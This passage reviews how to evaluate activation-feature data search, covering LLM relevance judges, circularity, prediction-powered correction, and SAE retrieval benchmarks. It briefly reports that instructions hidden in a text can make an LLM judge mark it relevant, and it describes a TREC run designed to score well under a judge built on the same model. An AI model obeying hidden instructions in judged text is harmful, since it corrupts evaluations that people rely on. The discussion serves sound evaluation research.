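GPT-4o's best average kappas are within the range Parry and colleagues found between people, which was 0.31 to 0.44 with two grades and 0.17 to 0.28 with four. The comparison is rough, because kappa depends on the mix of texts, and Arabzadeh and Clarke gave GPT-4o similar numbers of passages from each grade. All three judges are also old by 2026 standards, and newer models may agree with people more closely.

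When GPT-4o made yes-or-no judgements, the standard deviation in kappa was about 0.31 across prompts written by people, larger than their average kappa, and about 0.05 across prompts written by models. The people who wrote prompts all had experience with language models and had published in information retrieval, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee a good prompt. Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that yes-or-no judgements are less sensitive to the prompt than graded ones, but in their data GPT-4o's kappa varied more for yes-or-no judgements, perhaps because its graded kappas were low and had little room to vary.

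UMBRELA's prompt was among the best for graded judgements with all three models. It tells the judge to consider the searcher's intent, then how well the passage matches it, then how trustworthy the passage is, before choosing a grade. Arabzadeh and Clarke suspect that these steps stop the model from relying on its own idea of relevance. A prompt for judging hedging could similarly have the model check whether the question has a plain answer, then whether the response gives it, before reaching a verdict.

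The prompt's tone may also affect the model's judgments. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) studies this with 15 prompt wrappers and treats tone as a shift in how strictly the model judges. An evaluator should try several prompts on texts that people have judged, choose one, and measure its agreement with human judgments on other texts.

In a test of a single feature, an LLM judge that marks too many texts as relevant will inflate the measured precision. Judging more texts with the same model will narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

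### The case against replacing people

Clarke and Dietz accept that UMBRELA can rank the full set of systems at TREC 2024, but point out that the set included some very weak systems, which any reasonable judge would put at the bottom. Among the 20 best systems, the correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.51, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. Researchers usually want to know whether a new method beats the best existing ones, and the automatic judgements were least reliable for comparing top systems.

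Part of that drop may be noise. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that assessors had judged only 27 topics manually, and they don't report the same figure for a second group of human assessors. Close competitors are hard to tell apart whoever judges them, so the result doesn't show how much of the disagreement is specific to language models.

Soboroff objects on principle to using an LLM as the judge. He argues that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving it, so an LLM judge is another search system. If its judgements are the answer key, no other system can score higher, and a better system is marked wrong when it finds a relevant document that the judge rejected. Human judgements impose the same kind of limit, but Soboroff considers human performance the right ideal because search systems exist to serve people.

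He adds that anyone who trusted a model to judge relevance would simply use it as the search engine. Compute is a good reason not to do this for feature search, because an LLM judge has to read every text again for each new query, whereas stored activations can serve many queries. Measuring how closely a feature that needs little compute reproduces the LLM's judgments is useful, as long as nobody mistakes that for agreement with human judges.

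Soboroff also makes an exception for a judge that has more information about relevance than the systems it measures, such as a model trained on human judgements for the same topics. A written guide and human verdicts on some hedging responses might give the judge a similar advantage, if the people choosing the feature did not use those verdicts.

The circularity objection applies when a system and its judge rely on the same model. Clarke and colleagues submitted a run to TREC 2024 to exploit this. They pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o judge them, and put the ones it rated most relevant first. The run placed fifth under judgements from UMBRELA, which also uses GPT-4o, but 28th under human judgements.

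Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new rankings twice, once with the same grades and once with human judgements. Kendall correlations between the two sets of scores were lower than before:

| Systems compared | Original rankings | After reordering by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
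| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered systems, the correlation was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human judgements. Reordering did improve the results, since human scores rose consistently, but the automatic scores made the improvement look larger than it was.

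### When one model names, picks and judges

In feature search, the same language model can write a feature's description, choose the feature for a query, and judge the hits. Suppose a feature responds to polite phrases such as "you might want to let it cool". The model reads ten examples and describes the feature as "hedging language". It then selects the feature for the query "responses that hedge" and accepts the hits because it again mistakes politeness for hedging. Measured precision is high, although people following the guide would reject most of the hits.

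Jiang and colleagues used a language model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for all these tasks. Their evaluation is less circular than Clarke and Dietz's simulation, because many of the descriptions came from Goodfire and activations from a Llama model determined the order of the texts. A language model also wrote the example phrases that the strongest rival methods used in their searches, so shared errors of interpretation could raise the rivals' scores as well as the feature method's.

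Their experiment in which a language model reordered the top 50 results is closer to the simulation. If the same model, or a similar one, both reordered and judged the results, part of the improvement in precision may be the model agreeing with itself. Measuring how much would require human judgements.

An LLM judge can also be biased against activation features. Soboroff cites a study by Alaofi and colleagues in which models often wrongly accepted passages that contained words from the query. In a search for hedging, such a judge might accept an article about hedging and reject an evasive answer with no hedging words. That would favour a keyword or embedding search over a feature that detects hedging itself. Clarke and Dietz cite the same group's finding that instructions hidden in a text can cause a model to label it relevant. This could affect searches of chatbot prompts, which are full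 of instructions to a model.

To detect shared errors, an evaluator can have two model families each write descriptions and pick features for the same queries. Both families and a group of people then judge all the hits without knowing who picked which feature. These invented figures show what circularity would look like:

| Who picked the feature | Precision, judged by family A | Precision, judged by family B | Precision, judged by people |
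|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Family B | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Each family scores its own choice at least 12 points above the other's, while people see almost no difference. The human column is essential because both families may make the same mistake, especially if their training data is similar. For example, both might score politeness as hedging and so agree on the wrong result.

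The evaluator should also include a search in which no language model helped choose what to look for, such as one using a feature picked by hand, and compare the gap between model-judged and human-judged precision across the searches. If the gap is 20 points for the model-picked feature and 5 for the hand-picked one, the model's judgments are biased toward the model-picked feature. When the model and people disagree on about a fifth of texts, the evaluator needs about 100 human judgments per search to detect a 12-point difference between the gaps, and about 400 to detect a 6-point difference.

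### Testing features without descriptions

Leaving out the description removes one possible source of shared error. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) does this with a task called intruder detection. The judge sees five 32-token passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it at all. The task highlights the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder to disguise it. If the judge can find the intruder, the other four passages must have something recognisable in common, even if nobody can put it into words.

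Human judges averaged 64 per cent accuracy over 105 features from a small language model, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. On passages from the top tenth of activations, they averaged 78 per cent. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on about one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores for the features had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. For other models, the correlation ranged from 0.80 for Gemini Flash 2.0 down to 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time. As at TREC, a capable model ranked items in roughly the same order as people did. But Claude mostly gave features lower interpretability scores than people did, whereas the LLM judges at TREC were too generous, so an evaluator can't assume that LLM judges always err towards generosity.

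The human evidence is limited. The judges were the authors, who usually saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. On a smaller group of 40 features with three to five sets each, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. The stronger models mostly agreed with one another slightly more than with people. Errors shared by the models could explain this, but so could noise in the human scores, since the models judged more sets and had steadier scores.

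Paulo and Belrose also compared intruder detection with a common test in which a language model uses a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature. That test's scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. The description-based test may therefore give a low score to a feature whose activating passages people can recognise, possibly because the description is poor.

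In another version of the task, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among strong ones up to 51 per cent of the time. When the intruder was a strong passage among weak ones, the model did no better than chance, and its accuracy was sometimes as low as 13 per cent. Only the model did this version, so the failure could come from the features or from the judge.

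Intruder detection has no query, so it can't measure whether a search returns the right texts. If all four passages were polite suggestions, the feature would get a perfect score but be useless for finding hedging. The test could still help a searcher discard incoherent features before paying people to judge hits from the rest.

### Correcting the model with a small human sample

An evaluator can use a model to judge many texts and people to measure its errors. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies to ranked search results. For precision, the estimate is

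$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

where $m$ is the model's verdict on a hit, $h$ is the human verdict, and both are 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. The first part is the model's precision over all *N* hits. The second part is the average difference between human and model verdicts on a random sample of *n* hits.

Suppose a feature returns 2,000 hits and the language model labels 62 per cent of them relevant. People then label a random 100 of the hits without seeing the model's labels. If the model labelled 62 of these relevant and people label 50 relevant, the correction is −0.12 and the corrected precision is 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50.

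The human sample alone also gives 0.50, but the model helps when the sample is unusual. If the model accepted 70 of the 100 randomly sampled hits and people accepted 57, the human sample alone would give 0.57. The correction would be −0.13 and the estimate 0.49. The estimate is lower than 0.57 because the model accepts a smaller share of all 2,000 hits than of the sample, so the sample contained too many likely positives.

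The width of the interval depends on how often the model and people disagree, as well as on the average difference:

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only, 2,000 hits | 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| People only, 100 hits | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Corrected: model wrongly accepts 12 of the 100 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Corrected: model wrongly accepts 22 and wrongly rejects 10 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 |

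The first interval is narrow but doesn't include the human figure, because it accounts for sampling error but not the model's bias. In the third row, the model makes few mistakes, and combining its labels with the human ones gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone. In the last row, the mistakes partly cancel out in the total, but they add enough noise to widen the interval slightly. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives an unhelpful model less weight, which would narrow that interval to about 0.41 to 0.59.

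Most of the interval's width comes from the small number of human judgments. In the third row, having the model judge 20,000 hits instead of 2,000 would narrow the interval only from ±0.067 to ±0.064, while having people judge 400 instead of 100 would narrow it to about ±0.038. The corrected figure also depends on the annotators' standard, so it will be too high if they are too generous.

The sample of texts that people grade has to be random, or the evaluator has to weight it. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a proposal to calibrate a model on a few human grades, then use people only where the model's confidence is low. This saves work, but it would miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence, such as treating every polite suggestion as hedging. An evaluator can send people more of the low-confidence texts, as long as the high-confidence ones keep some known chance of selection.

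Each search needs its own correction, since the model may accept irrelevant texts more often in one search's results than in another's. Estimating recall also requires human judgements of texts outside the hits. In the running example, suppose people have found the 160 relevant texts among those that activate the feature, and a model reads the 9,100 texts with zero activation. If it accepts 36 of the 40 relevant ones and 1 per cent of the others, it accepts 127 texts. Counting all 127 as relevant would put recall at 0.56 instead of 0.80.

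People can instead check all 127 texts that the model accepted and find the 36 relevant ones, which shows that recall is at most 0.82. They then judge a random 500 of the 8,973 texts that the model rejected. There is about an 80 per cent chance that they find nothing relevant, in which case the 627 human judgements show that recall is probably between 0.64 and 0.82. Judging a random 500 texts with zero activation, and finding two relevant, left a wider range of 0.55 to 0.97.

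## How well have activation features retrieved data so far?

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark tests property-based retrieval directly, but it uses a language model to judge relevance. Other researchers have used human judgements to test how well sparse autoencoder (SAE) features retrieve passages that answer a question.

### A benchmark for property search

Jiang and colleagues assembled six collections of 10,000 texts each. Two hold prompts and responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The other four hold reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, documents from the Pile, biology abstracts, and short stories from Reddit. All the texts are shorter than 2,048 tokens, the most the SAE's online interface accepts, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well max-pooling works on long documents.

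They wrote 30 to 50 queries per collection by hand, choosing properties that people who work with such data might care about. One query is for reasoning that relies on intuition, and another is for stories that break the fourth wall. But some queries are close to ordinary topic searches, such as the one for abstracts that mention the study of protein data, and the average scores include both kinds.

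In their description of the benchmark, Jiang and colleagues do not report comparing the language model judge's verdicts with human ones, so each score measures agreement with that model.

The feature search competed with these methods:

| Method | How it ranks the texts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | By similarity to the query |
| Gemini embeddings | By similarity to the query, in a mode designed for retrieval |
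| Qwen3 embeddings | By similarity to the query, with an instruction to find texts that have the property |
| BM25 with a language model | By keyword matches with phrases that the model expects in relevant texts |
| OpenAI or Gemini embeddings with a language model | By similarity to example phrases that the model writes |

BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search. In the last method, each example phrase produces its own ranking of the texts, and reciprocal rank aggregation merges the rankings:

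$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_j \frac{1}{c + r_j(d)}$$

Here $r_j(d)$ is the rank of text *d* for phrase *j*, and *c* is a constant, often 60. A text that ranks tenth for two phrases scores higher than one that ranks first for one phrase and thousandth for the other.

OpenAI embeddings with example phrases performed best among the alternatives to the feature search. The table gives mean average precision (MAP) and mean precision at 10 (P@10) for both methods and for a combination that merges their rankings.

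| Texts | MAP, phrases | MAP, features | MAP, combined | P@10, phrases | P@10, features | P@10, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 | 0.820 | 0.706 | 0.888 |
| Responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 | 0.722 | 0.764 | 0.842 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 | 0.527 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 | 0.740 | 0.832 | 0.898 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.817 | 0.773 | 0.863 |
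| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 | 0.750 | 0.856 | 0.890 |
| Average | 0.416 | 0.438 | 0.492 | 0.729 | 0.760 | 0.835 |

The feature search had a clearly higher MAP than its competitor on responses, reasoning traces and stories, about the same MAP on the Pile and biology abstracts, and a lower MAP on prompts. On the Pile, however, its first ten results were much better than the competitor's.

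Jiang and colleagues observe that the SAE works better on text resembling the chat data it was trained on. The scores only partly fit this. The feature search was outperformed on user prompts, even though they come from chats, and it did well on Reddit stories.

The combined search had the highest MAP on five of the six collections. The exception was reasoning traces, where it scored 0.396 and the features alone scored 0.409, although Jiang and colleagues write that the combined search beats either method by itself. The example phrases did worst on that collection, so merging the two rankings may have moved good results lower in the list.

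Combining helped elsewhere because the two methods find different texts. Jiang and colleagues compared how each method ranked the relevant texts, and the feature search's ranking differed most from the others. They also trained a classifier to predict from a response's embedding whether each feature would activate. Some features with clear descriptions were hard to predict, including ones for web addresses and command-line arguments. An embedding summarises a whole text and may lose such details, while max-pooling keeps them.

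### How firm are the differences?

Jiang and colleagues chose the temperature and the number of example phrases by their average MAP on the same queries they used for the final scores. Separate queries would have been safer. However, each of the two leading methods had only one setting to tune and used the same value for all six collections, so chance probably raised neither method's scores by much. The plain embedding searches had no such setting, so they were at a slight disadvantage.

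The choice of queries is a larger source of uncertainty. On user prompts, at the best settings for that collection, the gap between the two methods varied by query from 0.575 in favour of the features to 0.609 against them. If the standard deviation across queries is 0.25, the average gap over 40 queries has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.08. The largest difference in MAP between the two methods in the table is 0.076, so a different set of queries could change which method scores higher on a given collection.

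The features' advantage among the first ten results disappeared when a language model reread and reordered each method's top 50 texts. Average precision at 10 rose from 0.760 for features and 0.729 for example phrases to 0.857 for both. The combined search reached 0.889. A searcher who plans to read 50 texts may therefore gain little from replacing example phrases with features, but could gain from using both.

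These scores all measure searches that combine several features. The best temperature on average was 0.2, which spreads the weight over several features. A searcher who picks one feature and sets a threshold therefore can't use the MAP of 0.418 on chatbot responses to estimate how well the search will do.

### Which properties did the features find?

For each collection, Jiang and colleagues list the three queries on which the features gained most over the example phrases and the three on which they lost most. These are some of them, with average precision under each method:

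| Query, shortened | Texts | Example phrases | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes several languages | Prompts | 0.235 | 0.810 |
| Contains emojis | Prompts | 0.066 | 0.480 |
| Has a question-and-answer format | The Pile | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Pictures the problem visually | Reasoning traces | 0.192 | 0.667 |
| Includes time travel | Short stories | 0.386 | 0.721 |
| Asks about programming | The Pile | 0.759 | 0.197 |
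| Asks a philosophical question | Prompts | 0.577 | 0.114 |
| Contains sexually explicit language | The Pile | 0.436 | 0.063 |
| Expresses anger or hostility | The Pile | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| Reports a negative result | Biology abstracts | 0.175 | 0.049 |

Several of the largest gains concern a text's form, such as its layout or a switch between languages. A model can write an example phrase containing an emoji, but the phrase's embedding mostly reflects what the words mean. Several losses concern subjects, such as programming and philosophy, which embeddings represent well. The pattern has exceptions, such as time travel, which is a subject but appears among the gains. The lists also contain only extreme cases.

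The result for the philosophical query is puzzling because its top feature had a fitting description, "Fundamental philosophical or existential questions being posed". The feature may not have activated on many philosophical prompts, or less suitable features may have raised the weighted sums of irrelevant texts. The published scores don't show which of these happened.

Missing features may have affected the results for queries about sexual and hostile language. Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one reason about 4,000 features had no description. Some relevant features remained, such as the top one for the sexual query, which was described as "Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages". Still, anyone filtering harmful text out of a dataset should check whether the SAE's supplier has removed the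 features that would find it.

### How often does a feature miss texts like its own examples?

A feature can have a good description and still have poor recall. Tian and colleagues had a language model write imitations of passages that activate a feature, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of imitations that also activated it.

Only about 6 per cent of the features with high automatic interpretability scores had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. But a searcher can't easily tell which features have low sensitivity, because across 2,061 features the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24, and sensitivity had almost no relationship with how often a feature activates.

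The test was easier than a real search would be. Ten of the fifteen examples for each feature came from its strongest activations, so the new passages imitated clear cases. The examples were also short, with ten tokens on either side of the activating one. The test left out features that often did not activate on these short examples, which may favour simple features that need little context. Any activation above zero counted as a success, so a search with a higher threshold would miss more passages.

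In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues also gave the language model a description of the feature. The new passages then activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Searching by description has the same problem, because texts can fit a description without resembling anything that activates the feature.

The human check of the imitations covered 102 passages, including two control groups. Without knowing where each passage came from, readers graded it as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, closely related, weakly related or unrelated.

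| Source of the passage | Passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable, 96% at least closely related |
| An imitation that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one passage unrelated |
| An imitation written for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The third group shows that readers did not accept everything, which strengthens the case that the features caused most of the failures. But the groups are small, so the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at about 67 to 87 per cent for the failed imitations and about 64 to 93 per cent for the activating texts. One of the paper's three authors also helped with the grading, although the blinding limits how much this could have affected the grades.

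The readers' grades are human evidence about missed texts, which is harder to get than evidence about hits. But the readers had no query, so their grades are not relevance judgements.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with about a million features. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues accounted for how often each feature activates. It also appeared in smaller dictionaries built with seven different SAE designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, which is meant to reduce the problems of large dictionaries. Among SAEs with dictionaries of the same size, those that let more features activate at once had higher sensitivity.

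### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides a general concept among several narrower features. A small SAE might have one feature for hedging, while a larger one has separate features for medical disclaimers, legal caveats, vague forecasts and evasive answers. If each covers 50 of the 200 hedging responses in the running example, searching with one of them can't give a recall above 0.25. Each feature could still have a perfect sensitivity score, because the imitations of medical disclaimers, for example, would also be medical disclaimers.

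In feature absorption, by contrast, the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of its cases, where a more specific feature activates instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that fails to activate on algebra.

Absorption follows from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose the reader model represents mathematics by a direction **g** and algebra by an additional direction **s**. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. On a text about algebra, the model's state is

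$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$$

The SAE can reconstruct this state perfectly with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with one algebra feature that points in the direction $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$ and has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. A penalty on total activation favours the single feature, because it lowers the total from 2 to about 1.41. An SAE that allows only a fixed number of active features also benefits, because it can use the freed slot for another feature. Training therefore encourages the algebra feature to represent mathematics as well, and the mathematics feature stops activating on algebra.

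Absorption creates gaps in search results that a feature's description is unlikely to mention. Suppose 60 of 200 hedging responses are medical disclaimers, and a general hedging feature does not activate on them because another feature has absorbed them. Searching with the general feature then finds at most 140 of the 200 responses, a recall of 0.70, even with the threshold lowered to zero. The strongest hits would not reveal the problem. Tian and colleagues' test could miss it too, because the feature's examples contain no medical disclaimers for the language model to imitate.

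Adding the missing features to the search can fix both problems. The features produced by splitting are fairly easy to find if their descriptions resemble the query. To find an absorbing feature, a searcher can collect relevant texts that the general feature missed, perhaps by keyword search, and check which other features are strongly active on them.

Splitting and absorption may help explain why Jiang and colleagues got poor results when nearly all the weight went to one feature. They may also explain why two findings about dictionary size seem to conflict. Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries are less sensitive on average. But in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark tests of several SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, larger dictionaries retrieved texts better. Dictionary size mattered more than model size, since SAEs with about 16,000 features did about equally well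 on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain features that match a given query, and a weighted sum of features can find relevant data that a search with only one feature would miss. Neither study compared single features with weighted sums at each dictionary size, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Document search with human judgements

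Tests with human relevance judgements have mostly used ordinary questions. A common source is MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. For each query, people marked the passages that answer it, usually one. The standard score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10), which gives a query 1/*r* if the first marked passage appears at rank *r* in the top ten, and zero otherwise. TREC's Deep Learning track uses the same kind of passages, but its assessors graded many passages for each of a few dozen queries.

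*Decoding Dense Embeddings* built a search index from SAE features and tested it on both. The SAE learned from the output of SimLM, a retrieval model that condenses each passage or query into one embedding, so the method needs no max-pooling. A query passes through the same SAE as the passages, and each passage receives the score

$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i \in q \cap d} f(q,i)\,f(d,i)\,\text{idf}(i) \qquad\qquad \text{idf}(i) = \log\frac{|D|}{1+n_i}$$

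The sum covers the features that are active in both the query and the passage. The function *f* levels off at high activations, so a single very active feature can't dominate. For passages, it also adjusts for total activation. The last factor gives less weight to features that are active in many passages, where $n_i$ is the number of passages in which feature $i$ is active and $|D|$ is the size of the collection.

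| Search | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | TREC 2019, nDCG@10 | TREC 2020, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keywords | 0.183 | 0.506 | 0.478 |
| SPLADE v2, which learns weights for words | 0.340 | 0.683 | 0.671 |
| SAE features, up to 24 per passage | 0.343 | 0.643 | 0.593 |
| SAE features, up to 65 per passage | 0.368 | 0.686 | 0.634 |
| SimLM embeddings | 0.411 | 0.714 | 0.697 |

The larger feature index scored between 90 and 96 per cent as high as SimLM and easily beat keyword search. It scored about the same as SPLADE v2 on the 2019 queries but lower on the 2020 ones. The comparison left out newer versions of SPLADE, which perform better because of more elaborate training. The feature method's main advantages were a smaller index and less computation. The 24-feature version took up 0.57 gigabytes, compared with 2.6 for SPLADE v2.

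A harder test used the 988 MS MARCO queries for which BM25 did not place the marked passage among its first 1,000 results. In one case, the query used the word "womb" and the passage used "uterus". On the 988 queries, the larger feature index had an MRR@10 of 0.143, compared with 0.106 for SPLADE v2 and 0.185 for SimLM. Features can therefore find relevant passages that share few words with the query. But they scored 23 per cent lower than SimLM, although *Decoding Dense Embeddings* describes the result as on par with it.

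Human annotators also tested the feature descriptions. For each of 600 passages, they saw descriptions of its active features, with activation strengths, and tried to pick the passage out of ten, succeeding 94 per cent of the time. The other nine passages were chosen at random, so they were probably about different subjects. The result shows that several descriptions together can identify a passage's subject, but not that any one feature finds all the passages on that subject.

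*Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), from the research centre NAVER LABS Europe, uses token activations, as Jiang and colleagues do. Its system, SPLARE, takes an existing SAE for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and max-pools the activations after compressing them:

$$u_i(d) = \max_{t \in d}\log\bigl(1+a_i(t)\bigr) \qquad\qquad s(q,d) = \sum_i u_i(q)\,u_i(d)$$

The system usually keeps at most the 40 strongest features of a query and the 400 strongest of a document. The SAE stays fixed, but the language model beneath it is trained further on search queries. Before that training, a text has a few thousand active features after pooling. Searching with a threshold of zero should give a similar number, because many weak activations count as hits.

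The researchers built a second system with the same language model and training, but it represents texts by weighted words from the model's vocabulary instead of features. The comparison is fair because the two systems differ mainly in the units they use for matching. In the following tests, both learned only from English queries. The figures for multilingual data, code and BEIR, a set of search tests from various fields, are averages over many datasets.

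| Test | SAE features | Vocabulary words |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, MRR@10 | 0.408 | 0.400 |
| TREC 2019, nDCG@10 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| TREC 2020, nDCG@10 | 0.773 | 0.759 |
| BEIR, 13 datasets | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Multilingual search | 0.563 | 0.543 |
| Code search | 0.551 | 0.573 |

In English, features and words did about equally well. Features had an advantage across languages, probably because many of them respond to a concept in whatever language it appears. Features did worse on code, where the most active ones were often too general, and the researchers suggest training a separate SAE on code. Scores rose each time the researchers doubled the dictionary, from about 16,000 features to about a million, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' results on Gemma.

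### Why these scores don't carry over to property search

Both document-search systems turn the query into features in the same way as the texts. This works when a question and its answer are about the same subject. A question about the uterus activates features for anatomy and pregnancy, and so does a passage that answers it. But the query "responses that hedge" mentions hedging without being hedged itself, so it would probably activate features for the subject of hedging, and the search would return advice on avoiding it. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the query with feature descriptions, but this introduces the errors in descriptions discussed earlier.

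The systems also match texts on dozens of features at once. If one feature misses a passage about pregnancy, ten others may still be active. A search for hedging may have only one or two useful features, so recall falls more when one of them fails to activate on a relevant passage.

SPLARE's scores depend on further training too. Its language model learned from another model's relevance scores to produce activations that help the SAE match queries with documents. The researchers argue that keeping the SAE fixed preserves what its features mean, but the results don't show how well the same features would retrieve documents without the language model's further training.

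The human judgements in these tests support using many features together to find texts on a subject. Neither study had people judge the results of a search for a property such as tone or hedging.

### Features against simple probes

A searcher who already has relevance judgements doesn't need SAE features. They can use the judgements to train a probe, which is a simple classifier that works directly on the reader model's activations. In effect, the probe finds a new direction for the searcher's concept instead of choosing one from the SAE's dictionary.

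*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes across many labelled datasets. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* cites this work as evidence that SAEs can perform poorly on some practical tasks, though its own system uses them successfully.

The comparison with probes applies only to searchers who have labels. Someone with only a query can't train a probe, but can immediately look for a feature with a matching description. Features also let a searcher browse a dataset for properties nobody thought to label. These advantages of features shrink once annotators have judged a few hundred texts to test a feature, because those judgements can also train a probe. An evaluator could use half of the judgements to train the probe and to choose the feature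 and its threshold, then score both methods on the other half. If the probe has higher precision at the same recall, it is the better choice for that query.
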